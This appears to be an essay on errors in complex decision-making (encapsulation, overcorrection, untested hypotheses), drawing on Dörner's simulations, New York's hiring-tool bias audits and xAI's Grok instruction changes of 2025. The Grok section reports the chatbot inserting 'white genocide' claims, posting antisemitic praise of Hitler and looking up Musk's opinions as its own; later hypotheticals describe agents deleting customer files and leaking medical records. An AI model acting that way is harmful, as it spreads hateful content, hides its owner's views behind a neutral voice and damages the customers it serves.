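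## Encapsulation: retreat into a manageable detail

Schaub describes one mayor of Lohhausen who worked on how easily old people could make a telephone call. The mayor calculated the average walking time to every telephone box in town and used a ruler to decide where new ones should go, which left no time to plan for the town's main problems. Unlike a vagabond, who leaves a problem when it gets hard, this mayor stayed with a problem that remained easy.

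In encapsulation, people retreat from the main problem and choose tasks by their chance of success instead of by importance or urgency. Schaub considers all three criteria reasonable, so it is fine to prefer the easier of two equally important tasks, but it is a mistake to consider only the chance of success. He expects this mistake when people feel so unsure of themselves that they dare to tackle only small problems.

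Vagabonds often choose topics in the same way, but people who encapsulate have guessed correctly how hard their topic will be, so difficulty doesn't make them leave it. This may be why the less steady participant in Dörner's topic diagrams both jumped between topics and got caught in details.

### Several names for one retreat

Dörner and Güss mention another name for encapsulation, "encystment", which the psychologist James Reason took from Dörner's early work. Both terms mean dealing with a small aspect of a problem in too much detail while neglecting the main ones.

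"Entrenchment" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Dörner and Güss use it for continuing to collect detailed information instead of acting, which is one form of encapsulation. Schaub uses "dogmatic entrenchment" for refusing to accept facts that contradict one's worldview, which has more to do with bad hypotheses than with the choice of tasks.

Schaub also distinguishes two directions of flight. In horizontal flight, a person retreats to a familiar part of the real task, like the mayor with the ruler. In vertical flight, the person retreats into their imagination, where every plan works, and stops comparing plans with reality. Horizontal flight at least does some good, since the old people of Lohhausen could have used the telephone boxes.

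People can also become absorbed in a subgoal. Schaub's example is a development planner who wants to improve irrigation, starts on a dam, and puts so much energy into it that they forget it was only one of several tasks. This looks like encapsulation, but the planner had a sound reason to start on the dam, and it may well be the hardest task in the project.

Dörner and Güss's list of 24 errors includes encapsulation under four other headings: entrenchment, avoiding decisions, overplanning and the single-focus strategy.

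### Ninety minutes before the first decision

In one version of Moro, groups had three hours to manage 24 simulated months. Some took 90 minutes to make their first decision. That left them an average of less than four minutes per month, instead of the seven and a half that an even split would have given.

Reading up on an unfamiliar region before interfering is prudent, especially where overgrazing can ruin the pasture for good, but Dörner and Güss object that the groups could never have finished. Nobody can collect everything about a system that size, and most of what people can collect is irrelevant to the next decision. The groups also needed to know how things change over time, which they could learn only by letting some months pass and watching.

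Dörner and Güss advise people to ask for a lot of information about the few things that matter, at a suitable level of detail. The head of Choco Fine, for instance, needs to know which districts of Vienna have the highest and lowest sales, and can then look at the customers there. Someone who looks up all eight kinds of chocolate in all 23 districts gets 184 figures and will struggle to make sense of them.

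Dörner and Güss concede that it is hard to tell which level of detail is right. This weakens the criticism a little, since a group that doesn't yet know what matters has to explore first. But the groups could have made one small, reversible decision in the first half hour and kept reading while it took effect.

Planning can replace action in the same way. One Choco Fine team wrote a detailed strategy for production and sales, with many medium- and long-term goals, and then could not adapt it to what happened. Dörner and Güss think that managers in such a changeable market do better to muddle through and learn as they go.

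They do not report how the tribe fared under the Moro groups that waited so long, so it is unclear how much damage the delay did.

### One fire out of three

The WinFire participant who let two fires spread had announced, "I will deal with this one fire first." He sent trucks and helicopters to it and cut down trees to contain it. Meanwhile two more fires broke out and spread quickly, until one was too big for his units.

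His first decision may have been right, since the other two fires seem to have started after it. His mistake was not reconsidering it when they did. Dörner and Güss doubt that he overlooked them, because the game shows fires in bright yellow and red on a dark green map. They suspect that he preferred one small fire he could control to three that might overwhelm him. But his remark could equally reflect a belief in finishing one job before starting the next, and a 15-minute game leaves little time to reconsider.

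Once all three fires were burning, an observer could have learned more by asking him which was the most dangerous. If he had named one of the other two and still left every truck where it was, he would have been choosing which fire to fight by how easy it was to manage.

The commander did have to concentrate on something. Schaub points out that people in complex situations can fail by having no priority as well as by clinging to one, so advice to watch everything would not have helped him much.

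### Why it feels like work

People who encapsulate usually feel that they are being diligent. They already know how to take notes and make calculations, and every finished table is a visible result. Responsible people are also expected to gather information before acting. And nobody can fail while still preparing, so the groups in Moro got no bad news as long as they kept reading. Dörner and Güss attribute this to a wish to protect a sense of competence, but they inferred the motive from observation and did not test it against other explanations. For example, the groups may simply have learned at school or at work to always study first.

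If things go badly later, such a group has a ready excuse that it was impossible to get all the relevant information. That was as true after five minutes as after 90, so it doesn't justify the wait.

The mayor with the ruler hardly needed an excuse, because the work would have looked impressive to anyone who judged it only by how far old people had to walk to a telephone.

### A decisive detail and a divided team

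Schaub argues that a behaviour is an error only in relation to a goal and a situation. This matters particularly for encapsulation, because it can look like careful work on a detail that deserves it.

Falling groundwater can lead to one of the main disasters in the Moro simulation, so a participant who spent half an hour on the groundwater level had not necessarily forgotten the tribe. An observer should therefore ask whether the person could say beforehand how the detail affects the main problem, and what they would have to find out before they could stop. A participant who fears that the wells will run dry needs to know how fast the water is falling, and can move on after finding out. The mayor with the ruler could hardly have given such a reason, and the choice would still have been a bad one if a telephone box had happened to save the town.

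In a team, one member may rightly work on nothing but telephone boxes if somebody else is dealing with unemployment. Encapsulation describes an individual's behaviour only if that person is responsible for the main problem. Suppose four engineers oversee a company's customer-service agents, and each looks after one area: speed, cost, tone or server reliability. All four may do excellent work while the agents give customers wrong answers about refunds. None of the engineers has retreated into a detail, but nobody is dealing with the main problem, and the manager who divided up the work is responsible for that.

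The same gap can arise when a law or contract only requires an auditor to examine one thing. The narrow focus is then not evidence that the auditor fears failure, because the auditor did not choose it.

### What New York's hiring audits measure

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

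*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains the required calculations. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, what share scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Auditors calculate this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

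Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect on the group, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a bad result, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) notes that the calculation omits disability, age and religion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Many tools fall outside the law. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that lobbying by large employers and software vendors helped to narrow the law's scope, and that only around 20 employers could be found that had published an audit.

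The test for scoring tools also has a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 2 to 18, or about 0.11. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues warned in *Local Law 144* (2023) that the measure misses such differences and cannot reliably detect bias.

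Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that had appeared by early November 2024. Nearly all reported results only for the groups that the law lists. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, so the ratios excluded them. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

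### Encapsulation or a narrow mandate?

Much like the mayor with the ruler, these auditors answer a small question exactly but learn little about whether the hiring is fair. The evidence suggests, however, that they do so because their mandate is narrow rather than because of encapsulation.

The auditors described the problem clearly in public, which people who have retreated from a problem do not usually do. The criticism by Filippi and colleagues came from Holistic AI, a firm that later produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick's collection. Practising auditors wrote in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough. In most of the interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted, auditors called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients.

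At least one firm also had a broader method available. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their company, Eticas, tailored its broader framework for testing bias to the law's requirements.

The mandate is only part of the explanation, because the law sets a minimum and auditors could have tested for more. Their published results show that they rarely did. The simplest reason may be money, since an employer who has already met the legal requirement has little to gain from paying someone to find more faults. Some auditors may also have done wider tests that their clients kept private, as employers need to publish only a summary.

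The auditors are responsible for how they describe their results. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. A reader would think the audit had established much more than it had, and no law required that wording.

The city's enforcement is a separate case. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the agency's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. It had not used its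 own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt (2026) also call the enforcement gaps significant.

The agency's failure looks more like neglect or a lack of expertise than encapsulation. People who encapsulate tend to do their small task thoroughly, as the mayor did with the telephone boxes, but the agency did even its small task badly. The case does resemble encapsulation in that reading a posted summary is much easier than finding out whether a tool treats people fairly.

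The best evidence on this question would be the auditors' proposals to their clients. If auditors offered to test for age and disability and employers declined, the mandate and the market kept the audits narrow. Encapsulation is more likely if auditors never offered these tests, even to clients who had the data and would have paid. Researchers could also look at what the same firms do where no law prescribes a test. An auditor who is free to choose but returns to impact ratios whenever the rest of the hiring process is hard to examine fits Schaub's description well.

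New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) may provide a test of this kind. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, a far broader question than the bias audits cover. If the researchers answer it with another table of impact ratios, a narrow mandate will not be the reason.

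## Ad hoc overcorrection

While people who encapsulate leave the main problem alone, others tackle it directly but push too hard. For example, someone in a cold shower turns the tap towards hot but feels no change, because the water reaching them left the tap before they turned it. They turn it further and scald themselves a few seconds later, though each turn was an understandable response to the cold water.

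In ad hoc overcorrection, a person reacts to the latest bad news without working out how much to change or how long to wait, and makes a correction that is too large for the fault or comes before the last one has had time to work. Schaub treats improvising and misjudging the size of a correction as separate errors. Under "ad-hocism" he describes people who tackle each problem as it turns up, plan no measure properly and miss problems they could have expected. Under "wrong dosage" he notes that even the best plan can fail if people carry it out too strongly or too weakly.

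Improvisation and overcorrection can occur separately. The Moro team that drilled wells as soon as it read about the water shortage was improvising, but the wells were not an excessive response to the shortage. A committee that spends six months planning a ban that is far too broad is overcorrecting without improvising. Dörner thought that people act in an ad hoc and uncoordinated way when they feel helpless, as part of what he called the emergency reaction.

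### When a large correction is right

A large, fast correction can be the right one. In WinFire, a fire that needs one truck now may need ten in a few minutes, so it is sensible for a commander to send several at once. Dörner and Güss count waiting too long to act as an error. Participants often left their trucks in place at the start because nothing was burning yet, although a practice round had shown them how long a truck takes to reach a fire.

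OpenAI also made a large correction when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update instead of adjusting it. But it had evidence that the fault affected ordinary conversations, and it went back to a version whose behaviour it already knew. Adjusting the update would have meant testing another new version on the public.

Besides the size of a correction, an observer therefore needs to know how large the fault was and whether the person had measured it or only heard about one striking case. The observer also needs to know how long the previous correction needed to take effect and how much of that time had passed. If the person wrote down an expected result and a date for checking it, the correction was probably not ad hoc, even if it turned out to be too strong.

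### The cold store

The standard experiment on this error is far simpler than Lohhausen. Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner (1987), in *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System*, had people control the temperature of a simulated cold store by hand. In the version in Dörner's popular book, a supermarket's automatic cooling has failed, and the participant must keep the store at about 4 °C or the milk and cheese will spoil. The participant has a thermometer and a dial that runs from 0 to 200, but nobody explains which number produces which temperature.

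Andresen and Schmid explain in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* that the system is simple because the participant uses one dial to bring one temperature to a target. It is dynamic because the temperature also changes when nobody touches the dial. These changes are not linear, and the thermometer shows the effect of a new setting only after a delay.

The typical failure is an oscillation. The store is too warm, so the participant turns the dial towards cold. The thermometer barely moves, so the participant turns the dial further. By the time the first change takes effect, the participant has already turned the dial too far, and the temperature falls well below the target. The participant then turns the dial far in the other direction, and the store becomes too warm again. Some participants responded to these swings by guessing at strange rules for how the dial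 worked, which is a failure of hypothesis formation.

*Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, a later study that used the cold store in five countries, reports that only 20% of participants in the original research coped adequately. The study set out to test the prediction that people who adapted cautiously would do best, unlike those whose settings swung between extremes. The prediction fits the way the system works, because a participant who makes a small change and then leaves the dial alone can see what that change did.

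Most people failed in the cold store even though they had only one number to watch and one dial to turn. This is striking because the task had neither the 2,000 variables nor the vague goal that could explain failure in Lohhausen. The delay may not be the only cause, because participants also had to discover what the numbers on the dial meant. Someone who doesn't know how strong a correction is can easily overdo it even when the thermometer responds at once.

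Andresen and Schmid studied whether a graph helps people control the cold store. They compare the task to adjusting blood pressure with a drug or steering an economy with interest rates, and note that people often draw curves for such quantities. A graph might help because people don't have to remember the earlier readings, or because it helps them spot the pattern and work out a strategy. To separate these explanations, they gave 80 people two versions of the task, first a palm house and then the cold store, each for 100 time steps. Half had a graph for the first task and half had one for the second. If a graph teaches a strategy, people who had one in the palm house should control the cold store better afterwards, even without it. The published abstract describes this design but gives no result.

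### A worked illustration

The following arithmetic example shows how sensible corrections can add up to a disaster. It does not reproduce the equations of the cold store.

Let x be the error, for instance the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. At each step a person reads the error and removes a fraction k of it. The reading is two steps old, so the error develops as

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−2)

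Suppose the error has been steady at 10 for some time. The table shows what happens with three values of k, and when the person removes the whole error once and then waits for the readings to catch up.

| Step | k = 1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.1 | One full correction, then a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | −20 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | −20 | −1.1 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −10 | −2.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
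| 6 | 10 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | −2.3 | 4.0 | 0 |

With k = 1, the person tries to remove the whole error each time. The first correction brings the room to the right temperature, but the next two readings still show it 10 degrees too warm, so the person lowers it by another 10 degrees twice. The room is now 20 degrees too cold. After that, the person is always responding to an outdated reading, and the swings keep growing.

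With k = 0.1 the error shrinks steadily. With k = 0.3 it shrinks faster, overshoots by a couple of degrees and then settles. Above about k = 0.62 it grows instead of settling. That limit would be 1 if the readings were only one step old, and 2 if they were up to date. The same size of correction can therefore be safe with current readings but make the error grow with old ones.

The last column is the most useful for judging people. Its single correction is as large as the first correction under k = 1, but it does no harm because the person then waits. Under k = 1, the harm comes from repeating the correction. An observer therefore cannot tell the two people apart by the size of their first correction alone.

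Waiting works this well only because the person knows exactly what a correction will do and nothing else disturbs the room. Without that knowledge, small steps are safer but slower. With k = 0.1, the error doesn't fall below 1 until the seventeenth step, and the milk may have spoiled by then.

Overcorrection also happens in business. Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* reviews research on how people manage stocks of goods. In the best-known task, the beer game, teams run a supply chain in which deliveries arrive some time after the order. A player who sees an empty shelf orders more, then orders again the next week because the shelf is still empty. The average team's costs were ten times those of a good benchmark strategy. Strohhecker also tested whether people manage stocks badly because they don't understand how inflows and outflows add up over time. Among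 79 business students, those who understood this better did somewhat better in a production game, but the link almost disappeared once he controlled for intelligence and economic knowledge.

### The milk chocolate

When its milk chocolate sales fell slightly, a group managing Choco Fine began to discuss whether to stop making milk chocolate altogether. Dörner and Güss classify this under "tough decisions" and object that sales in any market go up and down a little, so a small fall may mean nothing. They would have considered stopping production only after a dramatic fall.

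The proposal was out of proportion to the 4% fall in sales, and the delay played no part in this. One of its effects would also have been hard to reverse, since customers who can't find their usual chocolate may get used to another brand. The group could have first checked how much sales had varied in earlier months. If sales often moved by 5% either way, a 4% fall would have needed no correction.

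Dörner and Güss suspect that the group wanted to show its competence by doing something bold. From the group's conversation, they also infer that its members treated the chocolate almost as a person and wanted to punish it for selling badly. But in Dörner's earlier experiments, some participants did punish scapegoats. When a factory's output fell, they dismissed simulated workers en masse as a punishment, which was unlikely to raise production.

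The case is limited evidence, because Dörner and Güss describe a discussion and do not report that the group dropped the product. People propose drastic steps in meetings, and a team that talks a member out of one has handled the matter well.

### Grok's instructions, May to July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Its behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. A company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it tempting to change them.

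On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to posts about unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa. This stopped within about a day. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said it would publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

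By xAI's account, this first change was not an overcorrection, because it did not respond to a reported fault. The company's response was measured, addressing how the change had got through without altering Grok's general approach to politics.

The next change did follow a complaint. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", said Grok was parroting the traditional media, and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. In instructions published on 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

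On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims, which it had published about two days earlier.

On 12 July xAI said that an update late on 7 July to code that feeds the Grok account on X had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered extremist posts in kind. If this is right, the accident caused the worst of the episode and the size of the deliberate change on 6 July had little to do with it, although the sequence of a large change in one direction and a large change back resembles the cold store.

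xAI's explanation probably accounts for much of what happened on 8 July, but it can't account for everything. TechCrunch had already reported on 6 July that Grok was making claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood, a day before the faulty update. The deliberate instruction and the accidental one also resembled each other, so nobody could tell from the posts alone which was responsible. xAI could have found out by giving Grok the same users' posts with each set of instructions separately. It published no such comparison.

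Switching Grok off was a large correction, but the evidence plainly warranted it, because the harm was serious and continuing and the company could switch the replies back on. Removing the line at the same time was a reasonable precaution, though it made the cause harder to identify.

The best evidence of ad hoc overcorrection comes from the days that followed. On 10 July a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The New York Times reported in September 2025 that by the next day a new version of Grok named low fertility rates instead. This overnight change was improvised in response to a single answer, and it came too early, less than three days after the shutdown and before xAI had published its explanation of what had gone wrong. It is less clear whether the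 change was also too large, because that depends on how it affected thousands of other answers.

A further change on 15 July looks much more careful. Grok 4, the new model, had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and had found the "MechaHitler" meme when they asked for its surname. xAI explained what caused each fault, adjusted the instructions to address it and published the new wording. The company was evidently able to make a correction that fitted the fault while working just as fast as before.

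The record shows one fairly clear case of overcorrection, on 10 and 11 July, and one doubtful case, on 6 July. The instruction of 6 July was very broad for a complaint about one answer, but xAI had weeks to prepare it and may have tested it on many other answers. Internal test results from before 6 July would show whether the change was ad hoc. It was planned if xAI had measured how often Grok relied too heavily on the media and had chosen the wording that reduced this without other damage, and ad hoc if xAI had only the complaint.

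New instructions take effect at once, but operators find out what they have done only after a delay. Suppose new instructions cause one terrible answer in a thousand. A tester who reads 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing none, and will conclude that all is well. The public will find the terrible answers within hours. An operator who has changed the instructions twice more by then will not know which version to blame.

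### How an auditor can overcorrect

Other people, not the auditor, adjust the system in response to the auditor's findings, and they may follow a recommendation more strictly than the auditor intended.

The timing can go wrong in the same way as in the illustration. Suppose a company's customer-service agents approve too many refunds, and an auditor who reports every quarter recommends a lower limit. The company needs three months to introduce it. For the next report, the auditor uses data from before the change, finds that refunds are still too high and recommends lowering the limit again. By the time the first reduction appears in the data, the company has made a second and is preparing a third, and its agents are turning away customers with broken goods. Each report describes its data correctly, but the auditor fails to ask which limit was in force when the agents made those decisions.

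Auditors can avoid this by putting two dates on every finding, one for the data and one for the last change to the system. If the system changed after the data was collected, they should note that the fault may already be gone and wait until the next audit to follow up or make a new recommendation.

An auditor can also overcorrect, for example by recommending that a person approve every action of every agent after one agent deletes a customer's file by mistake. This rule would have prevented the deletion, but it would also produce thousands of requests a day. Reviewers would soon approve them without reading, and the next deletion might slip through more easily. Requiring approval only for deletions would fit the fault much better. The broad rule might still be right if the logs showed that agents had nearly caused damage in many other ways.

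An exaggerated severity label can also cause overcorrection. If an auditor calls a fault "critical" just to get the report read, the operator may shut down a service when a small repair would have been enough. After this happens a few times, the operator will start to discount the label, even when the auditor means it.

Auditors' corrections can be harder to undo than operators'. xAI could remove a line from Grok's instructions in two days, but a rule that an auditor recommends may enter a company's policy, contracts and staff training, and the auditor may not return for a year. Anyone who later wants to relax the rule has to explain why they are ignoring an audit. A recommendation for a new rule should state what the auditor expects it to change, when someone should check, and what result would justify withdrawing it.

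An auditor can also be too cautious. If agents are sending customers' medical records to strangers, the auditor should recommend stopping them today, even if the logs cover only one morning, because nobody can get the records back. The operator can restart the agents once someone has found the cause.

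## Failure to form hypotheses

People can fail by having no testable assumption about what causes what, by having one that is too simple, by never testing their assumption, or by explaining away whatever contradicts it. For example, someone who has never thought about the five-second delay in their shower may scald themselves every morning, and will probably think the tap is faulty. If they knew about the delay, they would turn the tap once and wait.

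### From no model to one that nobody may question

According to Scattered Thoughts, some participants in Dörner's experiments with simple systems seemed to form no idea of how the system worked. They noticed only that a certain setting had come before a certain reading. Schaub thinks people typically rely on assumptions they have never spelled out, which is nearly as bad because they can't check an assumption they haven't noticed.

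Other people have a model that is too simple. Schaub uses the term "central reduction" for tracing every problem to a single cause, as when a manager attributes everything to employee happiness. He quotes Dörner's explanation that this is tempting because it saves analysis at the start and, later, time in gathering information and planning. Simplifying isn't always wrong, since one bottleneck may be holding up a whole factory. Schaub objects only when people deny that the other variables matter.

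People can also fail to test a reasonable assumption. Schaub says many people collect information to confirm what they already believe. A mayor who thinks the town's young people are lazy will ask how many of them turned down a job, but not how many applied for one and got no reply.

When contradictory evidence does turn up, people may explain it away. Some say that their rule is correct but that one-off circumstances prevented it from working. Others blame an enemy, such as a foreign secret service or the experimenter. Adding an exception to a rule can also improve it, though an exception like "except this year" can't be tested later. "Building houses creates jobs, except in winter" may be a better hypothesis than the original because anyone can check it next winter.

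These failures need different remedies. One team in the Choco Fine simulation decided to advertise its products as modern. It then paid for market research and learned that customers did not much care about modernity, but it kept the advertising as it was. Dörner and Güss suspect that the team was tired of discussing the subject and wanted to keep the peace. Telling this team to gather more evidence would have been pointless, because it had not acted on the evidence it already had.

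### What the mayors asked

In Dörner's Lohhausen simulation, the successful mayors came to ask fewer but more detailed questions and more often restated the answers. Restating "353" as "353 school leavers without a place", for instance, reminds a mayor that the number refers to people, which makes it easier to wonder why they have no place.

*The Logic of Failure Response*, a student's post about Dörner's popular book, says that good participants asked "why" more than "what". Another reader's account, Why Iraq Happened's *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), adds that the good mayors tested their hypotheses more often, while the bad ones took events at face value and thought that proposing an explanation was enough. It quotes a line about the bad mayors: "Instead of generating hypotheses, they generated 'truths.'"

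This may explain why the good mayors needed fewer questions. A mayor who asks why school leavers can't find training places can go on to ask whether local firms have no places or reject the applicants. Either answer rules out one explanation, so the next question can be narrower. Knowing only the unemployment rate would give the mayor no particular reason to ask for one number next instead of another.

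However, the direction of cause is uncertain here too. A mayor whose town is running smoothly has less to ask about and can go into more detail. The two groups asked questions in much the same way at first, which suggests that the good mayors developed their better style of questioning while governing, rather than bringing it with them. But that change could have been either a cause or a result of their success.

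Asking "why" is not enough if people accept an empty answer. A useful explanation gives them a reason to expect something they haven't yet seen. A manager who asks why sales are falling and hears that customers are disloyal has learned nothing, unless disloyalty would also show up elsewhere, such as in a rival's sales.

### A thousand cattle

A team in Moro worked out how many cattle the tribe needed. The Moros slaughtered 150 a year, and the team assumed an annual growth rate of 25%. A herd of 1,000 would therefore gain 250 animals a year, more than enough to replace those slaughtered. The team sold all the cattle above 1,000 and at first made a lot of money.

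Dörner and Güss point to three things the team left out. Young cattle don't breed, so the herd's growth rate depends on the ages of the animals. Many cattle die of sleeping sickness, which the tsetse fly spreads. The number of Moros was also growing, so they would slaughter more cattle each year. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to spend a lot of money to bring it up to the roughly 2,800 animals needed.

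An example with invented figures shows how quickly the calculation goes wrong. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 cattle are too young to breed and the other 600 produce 25 calves per hundred. That makes 150 calves, as many as the tribe slaughters. If disease kills one animal in ten, the herd falls to 900 in the first year instead of growing to the 1,100 the team expected. The next year, the smaller herd has to feed more people.

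The figure of 2,800 also allows a rough estimate of the team's error. If a herd of that size could just sustain a slaughter of 150 a year, its annual growth after deaths from other causes would be about 5%. If the slaughter had doubled by then, the rate would be about 11%, still less than half of what the team had assumed.

This team did better than many others in that it stated its hypothesis openly and with numbers. The numbers implied that the herd should grow by 100 in the first year. The team could have found out that the hypothesis was wrong by asking the facilitator for the number of cattle after a year. Dörner and Güss say that the team's members did not question the information behind their hypothesis, but do not say whether they checked the size of the herd.

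The team's early income may have reassured it, but selling hundreds of cattle brings in money that year whether or not the remaining 1,000 are enough. The team had good reason to sell some, because too many cattle can ruin the pasture, but it could have sold them in stages and counted the herd after each sale instead of selling down to 1,000 at once.

### Thirty thousand flies

The Moro team that gave up spraying, and lost many of its cattle as a result, had counted the tsetse flies correctly. But a steady count of about 30,000 could mean either that the insecticide did nothing or that it killed flies as fast as they bred.

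To test the explanations, the team needed to know how the number of flies was changing before spraying began or how it changed after spraying stopped. The standard briefing for Moro mentions that tsetse flies have increased, and if a rising population levels off just when spraying begins, the spraying is probably working. When spraying stops, the number of flies should rise if the insecticide has been holding it down, and carry on as before if the insecticide is useless.

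The team cancelled the spraying because it had already decided that the insecticide was useless. Cancelling was the right experiment to test that belief, but the team did not treat it as one. If it had, it would have asked for the number of flies soon afterwards and started spraying again at the first clear rise. Looking at the earlier figures first would have been safer still, since stopping may cause irreversible harm before it gives a clear answer.

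The people who run AI operations can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company hires someone to review its agents' work, and the number of agents then doubles while the total stays at 20 serious errors a month. Each agent now makes half as many errors on average, and the reviewer may be the reason. A manager who looks only at the total could conclude that the reviewer is a waste of money. Before dismissing the reviewer, the company could look at how many errors the reviewer caught and what would have happened if nobody had caught them.

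### Why the chocolate didn't sell

After a bad month in Choco Fine, one participant said that since the team had sold nothing, it should produce less. Dörner and Güss object that the team should first have asked whether the fall in sales was substantial and what had caused it. Cutting production is attractive because it always has a visible effect, but making less chocolate doesn't necessarily leave the company better off.

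Poor sales can have many causes, and two other teams assumed the wrong one. One team found that it was receiving too few orders and took measures that raised demand. When another product later sold badly, the team took the same measures, but this time the problem was a shortage of sales representatives. Nobody checked because, as one member put it, they knew how sales worked. The other team had strong demand for nut chocolate and had produced enough over the month, yet sold little. Its members decided that dealers must have had better offers elsewhere, but the factory had made none in the first half of the month, which they could have seen in the production table.

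| Cause of the poor sales | Likely remedy | Likely result of cutting production |
|---|---|---|
| Customers don't want the product | Change the product, price or advertising | Less unsold stock |
| Too few sales representatives | Hire more | Less unsold stock, but still too few sales |
| Production comes too late in the month | Produce earlier | Possibly even fewer sales |

The team with the nut chocolate did ask why, but it accepted the first explanation that sounded plausible, although a rival's better offer should have left some trace in the market data. Success can mislead people in the same way. One team saw that its bitter chocolate was selling very well and raised the price, not realising that customers bought it largely because it was cheap. Sales fell, and the team earned less than before.

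Dörner and Güss think a bold generalisation can be a good start to a discussion if everyone treats it as possibly false, because other members of the group will think of exceptions. For example, one participant declared that customers who had once gone elsewhere would never return, which was true only under certain conditions, such as when a competitor sold something similar. The group can correct a wrong hypothesis more easily when someone has said it aloud than when everybody silently shares it.

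### Managing without a model

An experienced operator may run a system well by feel, without an explicit theory of how it works, just as people ride bicycles without being able to explain how they balance. Psychologists have found something similar in the laboratory.

Funke, in *Solving Complex Problems*, describes Berry and Broadbent's Sugar Factory, in which participants choose one of 12 sizes of workforce at each step and try to keep production at a target. If W is the size of the workforce and P is the level of production, the simulation follows the rule

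P(t+1) = 2·W(t) − P(t)

Suppose production is at 6 and the target is 8. A workforce of 7 gives 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, which meets the target. But if the manager leaves the workforce at 7, production next falls to 2 × 7 − 8 = 6 and keeps alternating between 6 and 8. To hold production at 8 once it gets there, the manager has to raise the workforce to 8.

Few people would guess this rule, but participants did not need to know it to run the factory well. Berry and Broadbent found no significant link between how well people ran the factory and how well they answered questions about it afterwards. In a later version, where participants also had to deal with the head of a trade union, even those who did very well could not state the less obvious relationships. Some of the participants who controlled the cold store successfully were likewise unable to put their rules into words.

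One likely reason is that people can run the Sugar Factory from memory. The same workforce at the same level of production always gives the same result immediately, so a participant only has to remember what worked. Funke notes that the factory and similar tasks have no delays or hidden variables, do not change by themselves, and have only one or two goals. He asks whether they count as complex problems.

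The cold store experiment is better evidence for the objection, because the thermometer responds late, but most of the 54 students failed. Funke also reports Brehmer's research with a simulated forest fire, in which even a minimal delay in feedback had disastrous effects. Brehmer concluded that participants had no model for predicting the fire and only reacted to what they saw.

A further experiment shows that how well people control a system can differ from how well they understand it. Funke's *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* describes 32 students who could set the numbers of three species on an invented planet called Sinus and had to find out how these affected three other species. The species had nonsense names, so the students couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Half the students changed the numbers themselves, while each of the others watched the results that one of these students had produced.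 After four rounds of exploration, everyone had to bring the affected species to target numbers.

The students who had intervened reached the target more accurately, but their diagrams of what affected what seemed worse than those of the students who had only watched. In both groups, the researchers had also asked some students to predict the next result. These students scored an average of 1.02 for their knowledge of the system, against 0.57 for those who made no predictions. Knowledge was still useful, because students who understood the system better generally controlled it better. There were only eight students in each condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

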